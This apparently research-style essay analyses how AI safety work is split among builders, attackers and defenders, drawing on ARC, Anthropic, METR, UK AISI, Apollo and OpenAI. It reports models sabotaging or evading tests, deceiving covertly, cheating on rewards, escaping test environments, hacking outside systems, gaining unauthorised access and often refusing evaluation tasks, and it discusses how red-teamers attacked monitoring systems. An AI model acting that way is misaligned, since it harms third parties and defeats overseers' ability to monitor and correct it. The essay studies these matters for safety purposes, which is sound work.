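Because the same person builds and attacks in this arrangement, the builder learns of the attacker's findings at once and the attacker fully understands the proposal. Christiano can also switch roles as needed. He attacks when he has a proposal he can't fault, builds when every proposal looks doomed, and re-examines old attacks when he runs out of new ideas. The drawback is that the attacker isn't independent, so he may miss the same flaws he overlooked as a builder. ARC also acknowledges that the method may completely miss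 strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

Abram Demski extends the method in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. He treats it as a cooperative game in which both players want a plan that works, but each guards against a different error. On the natural reading, the builder tries not to miss a good plan and the breaker tries not to accept a bad one. A helpful breaker looks for counterexamples that rule out many similar proposals at once. It is a good sign for the plan if the breaker can find only a fiddly technical objection. Demski also lets the builder argue that a plan will probably work, as long as they state the assumptions that make the counterexamples unlikely.

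A commenter on Demski's post objects that players can abandon a promising approach because of a danger that experiments might rule out. For example, an AI rewarded for approaching diamonds might come to value diamonds or whatever produces the reward. The commenter thinks experiments could help show when each outcome occurs. A breaker, however, may treat the second possibility as decisive and push the builder towards ever stranger designs. Demski replies that the builder can answer a counterexample and return to an approach that looked unpromising.

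How much this matters depends on how much work an idea takes. In the earlier example of early and late attacks, the early attack stopped being worthwhile once it rejected more than about 29% of sound ideas. If the attack took no time because it was done on paper before anything was built, the limit would rise to 60%. A breaker can therefore be much harsher with a sketch than with a prototype, provided new ideas are easy to find.

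### A separate team inside the company

Anthropic set up its Alignment Stress-Testing team in 2024 under Evan Hubinger. The team's mandate, quoted in the discussion thread *Frontier Red Team, Alignment Science, Finetuning, and Alignment Stress Testing*, is to red-team the company's alignment techniques and evaluations by demonstrating ways they could fail. A commenter there contrasts this team with Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tries to bring out what a model can do. Of the two, only the Stress-Testing team is clearly attacking safety techniques.

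Evan Hubinger's team works largely with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw in order to study it. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger discusses "Sleeper Agents", a project that trained models to be deceptive and found that the deception persisted through safety training. Such a model is a finding in itself, and builders can also use it to test better training methods. They may then fit their methods to that one model, so Hubinger planned to hold back other model organisms as a fresh test. This is easier than keeping some attackers away from the builders altogether, though the attackers still have to keep the reserved models secret.

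The team also reports to the people who decide whether a model is safe enough. *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (Hubinger, 2024) describes an internal review requirement in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk. In 2025 the team drafted a review of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then reviewed the same report from outside, and lists the team's unredacted draft among the evidence it received (METR, 2025).

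METR again received a draft internal review when it examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile rewritten its policy and added checks for special cases, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report if the decision to proceed rests partly on Anthropic adding little to existing risk. An outside party must review the report if Anthropic considers it significantly redacted and the model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar.

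An attacking team inside the company can see almost everything and start as soon as the builders have something to test. But the builders and attackers ultimately answer to the same managers, who also decide whether to delay a release because of a finding. A written review reduces this problem only if someone outside the company reads it.

### Outsiders with limited access

Outside testers are freer to criticise but usually know less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers often get little time and limited access to models and information. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it.

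Early outside testing also did little to inform the public. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, had no right to disclose its findings outside the laboratories. No one formally expected the tests to affect the decision to deploy. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (2024) reports that METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023. Findings could reach builders under the non-disclosure agreements, but nobody outside the laboratories could check whether the builders had acted on them.

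More time and information can change what testers find. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's government testers got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its users, and learned how it worked before attacking the released version. They found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an adversary because of the product's other protections. After further analysis, they found an attack that succeeded about half the time. If they had stopped earlier, they might have reported the flaws as harmless. But because they attacked the released version, the public was already using the flawed product when they found the attack.

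Outside researchers sometimes have to build tools before they can attack. UK AISI wanted to test whether three Claude models would sabotage safety research, but the models might notice the test and behave better. It therefore built a tool that simulates a coding assistant at work inside an AI company, starting from Anthropic's open-source testing software. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reports that the models couldn't reliably tell real use from the same tasks run in the simulation. When asked, however, they could tell the sabotage tests from ordinary work, because the tasks themselves revealed that they were tests.

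None of the three models sabotaged the research, although two of them often refused to take part. One of these was an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, so Anthropic could in principle have acted on a bad result before release. UK AISI warns that its method could miss a sophisticated model that sabotages research only when confident of success.

Attackers who work closely with builders can become builders themselves. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for hidden aims, built tests for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that they then developed a training method that cut such actions from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in another. Rare but serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly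 because they recognised the tests. Apollo's involvement probably got its findings to the builders faster than a published report would have, but because Apollo helped develop the method, somebody else should judge whether it works.

A rival laboratory can supply attackers who have plenty of experience as builders. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's public models, each using its own methods. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, they relaxed some external safeguards for the tests, which therefore examined the models more than the complete products. By the time they published, both companies had newer models that the tests hadn't covered.

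### Embedded evaluators

An investigation in August 2026 showed how much outsiders depend on the company they are examining. Agents running on OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, study what had happened. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings but said the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no payment for this kind of work, so evaluators can feel this pressure even when the company isn't paying them.

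In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators inside the company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

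Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out those in OpenAI's agreements of 16 November:

| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question |
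| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a narrow review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI (six people for four months) | Selected models, training data, test results, flagged behaviour, and researchers who can explain them | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

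Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Critics say these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. She values interviews because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects its relationships with evaluators to deepen.

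Embedded evaluators differ in how quickly their findings can reach builders. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models during training to help debug them, and that its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers. Those researchers can use a finding while training is still under way, but this makes Goodfire's role similar to that of an internal team. Formal reviews take longer. METR's *Updates* lists two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, published on 20 October and 5 November, so the public waited at least seven weeks for the first and nine for the second. Anthropic may have heard the main points sooner. For the February report, METR (2026) published one review of the original text and another covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

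Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Such restrictions protect trade secrets, but they make it harder for builders at one company to learn from failures at another, and they limit scarce attackers to testing one company's techniques at a time.

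Shorter visits can also be productive. In early 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported a similar result at OpenAI, where one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks on the task. Apollo's six people for four months amount to about 100 person-weeks, more than thirty times the effort of the test at Anthropic. That much effort may be justified for questions such as whether training encouraged a model to deceive, which require evidence from many stages of development. Several short visits by different people may be a better use of the same time for finding ordinary flaws in a monitor.

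### Specialists and people with experience in both roles

Specialists can bring skills that builders lack. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent drew on experts in both conventional cybersecurity and the security of AI agents, and few builders would have known both subjects well enough. Specialists can also catch flaws that a builder would keep overlooking. Suppose a builder who checks their own technique misses 30% of its flaws. If they check again and overlook four fifths of the flaws they missed the first time, 24% remain. A specialist who misses half of all flaws is less thorough than the builder, but would leave only 15% if their mistakes were independent of the builder's.

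Attackers who have also built techniques have other advantages. They know where designers tend to cut corners, can judge whether a repair is practical, and are better placed to write the kind of report Demski recommends, which rules out a whole class of designs instead of one example. Anthropic seems to value this experience. Clubic reports that the company requires embedded evaluators to understand how an evaluation can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims.

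These arguments are compatible if people change roles between projects rather than within one. A researcher who builds a safeguard this year could attack somebody else's next year, which would give them experience of both roles without asking them to find their own blind spots. Anthropic combined the roles differently when it overhauled its models' training environments. It asked the people who had built each environment to test and fix it, but every repaired environment also had to pass a separate review before it was used in training again. The builders' knowledge made repairs quicker, and the reviewers could catch what the builders had missed.

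Separating the roles doesn't help if the people in between discard the findings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed genuine warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

### Moving people under pressure

In early April 2026 Anthropic began a separate, company-wide effort to strengthen its security because it concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic disclosed the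 effort on 31 August, after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests.

Most of these people came from outside the pool of safety researchers, so the company greatly increased its defensive work without taking 150 people away from attacking or building safety techniques. N isn't really fixed in an emergency. But a company can probably borrow defenders more easily for computer security than for alignment, because engineers who can close network connections or remove unnecessary accounts may not be able to repair a method of training a model to be honest.

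The return criteria addressed two problems from the models of feedback by giving managers a reason not to move people back too soon and by defining success before the work began. But they couldn't ensure that people worked on the right target. Anthropic says the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The unauthorised access it reported in July happened in a third party's test environment where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. Adding attackers to look for neglected risks might have done more to prevent this than adding defenders to work through a list of known ones.

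Repairs to training environments had also fallen behind. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide on each one the automated monitors flagged. Some environments let a model cheat by earning the reward without doing the task. In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems that included cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and put them back only after fixing them.

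Suppose builders create 100 environments a week, ten of which are flawed, and defenders can fix eight a week. After half a year, 52 flawed environments are waiting. A four-week freeze on building lets the defenders clear 32 of them, or all 52 if the idle builders help and double the rate of repair. Once building resumes, the backlog grows by two a week again unless the builders make fewer mistakes or the defenders work faster. Anthropic tried to change these rates by writing a standard specification for environments and rebuilding its review process.

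Software repairs also lag behind the discovery of flaws. In the AI Cyber Challenge, automated systems found more new flaws than they repaired. When people have to clear the backlog of reported flaws, attackers can help most by showing which ones are real and which are urgent.

To see how unrepaired environments might affect a model, Anthropic also trained one on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor any public model Anthropic tested behaved as badly. Anthropic suspects that its investment in repair prevented more serious incidents. The experiment supports that, but it concentrated the flaws in one training run, so it doesn't show how much harm they would have done when mixed with thousands of sound environments.

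### What funders and researchers ask for

Funding decisions also show what people consider important, although few are described in terms of attacking, defending and building. In July 2024 Anthropic invited outside organisations to apply for money to develop new evaluations, which counts as building. According to *Anthropic cherche à financer une génération nouvelle et plus complète de benchmarks*, Anthropic wanted tests of whether models could carry out cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction or manipulate people. Anthropic said that demand for good safety evaluations exceeded supply.

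METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026 for work that includes studying models' autonomous abilities, evaluating monitoring systems, assessing risks and investigating incidents. Evaluating monitors is attacking, and so is much of risk assessment if it tests a company's argument that its models are safe. None of these activities is mainly repair. This may be a sensible division of labour, since the companies own the systems that need repairing, but it would be a poor one if they used outside findings to justify a release without fixing the flaws.

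In a public letter, more than 200 researchers, including the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, ask for evaluators to have independent control of findings, broad access to laboratories and protection from retaliation. The signatories chose themselves, so the letter isn't a survey of the field, and a signatory might still think that builders are scarcer than attackers. But it suggests that many researchers see the terms on which attackers work as an obstacle. If they are right, giving existing evaluators better access could help more than hiring new ones who face the same restrictions.

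Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* groups its goals under security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and says that many of them need large efforts across the company. Work on the first three could involve attacking, defending and building, so the roadmap doesn't show how researchers are divided between those roles.

### Why a chosen split may not be the best one

Organisations divide their researchers for reasons that also affect the results. A company moves people to defence when it expects trouble, so a simple comparison might show that companies with more defenders have more incidents, even if every defender prevents some. Evaluators work where companies let them in, and a company may do so because it expects a good report or because a scandal has left it little choice. A funder who pays for attackers may be filling a gap, following a fashion or supporting the organisation whose results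 are easiest to see.

Anthropic's reallocation, for example, is hard to evaluate. The serious incidents that came to light a few months later could be taken as evidence that it failed, and the absence of worse ones as evidence that it succeeded. Deciding between these views would require knowing what would have happened if the 150 engineers had stayed where they were, or if the company had assigned ten of them to attack its arrangements for third-party testing. The staged return of its teams could have provided better evidence if Anthropic had chosen at random which of the teams that met the criteria went back first. It could then have compared how many new flaws appeared in the systems that lost their extra defenders and in those that kept them.
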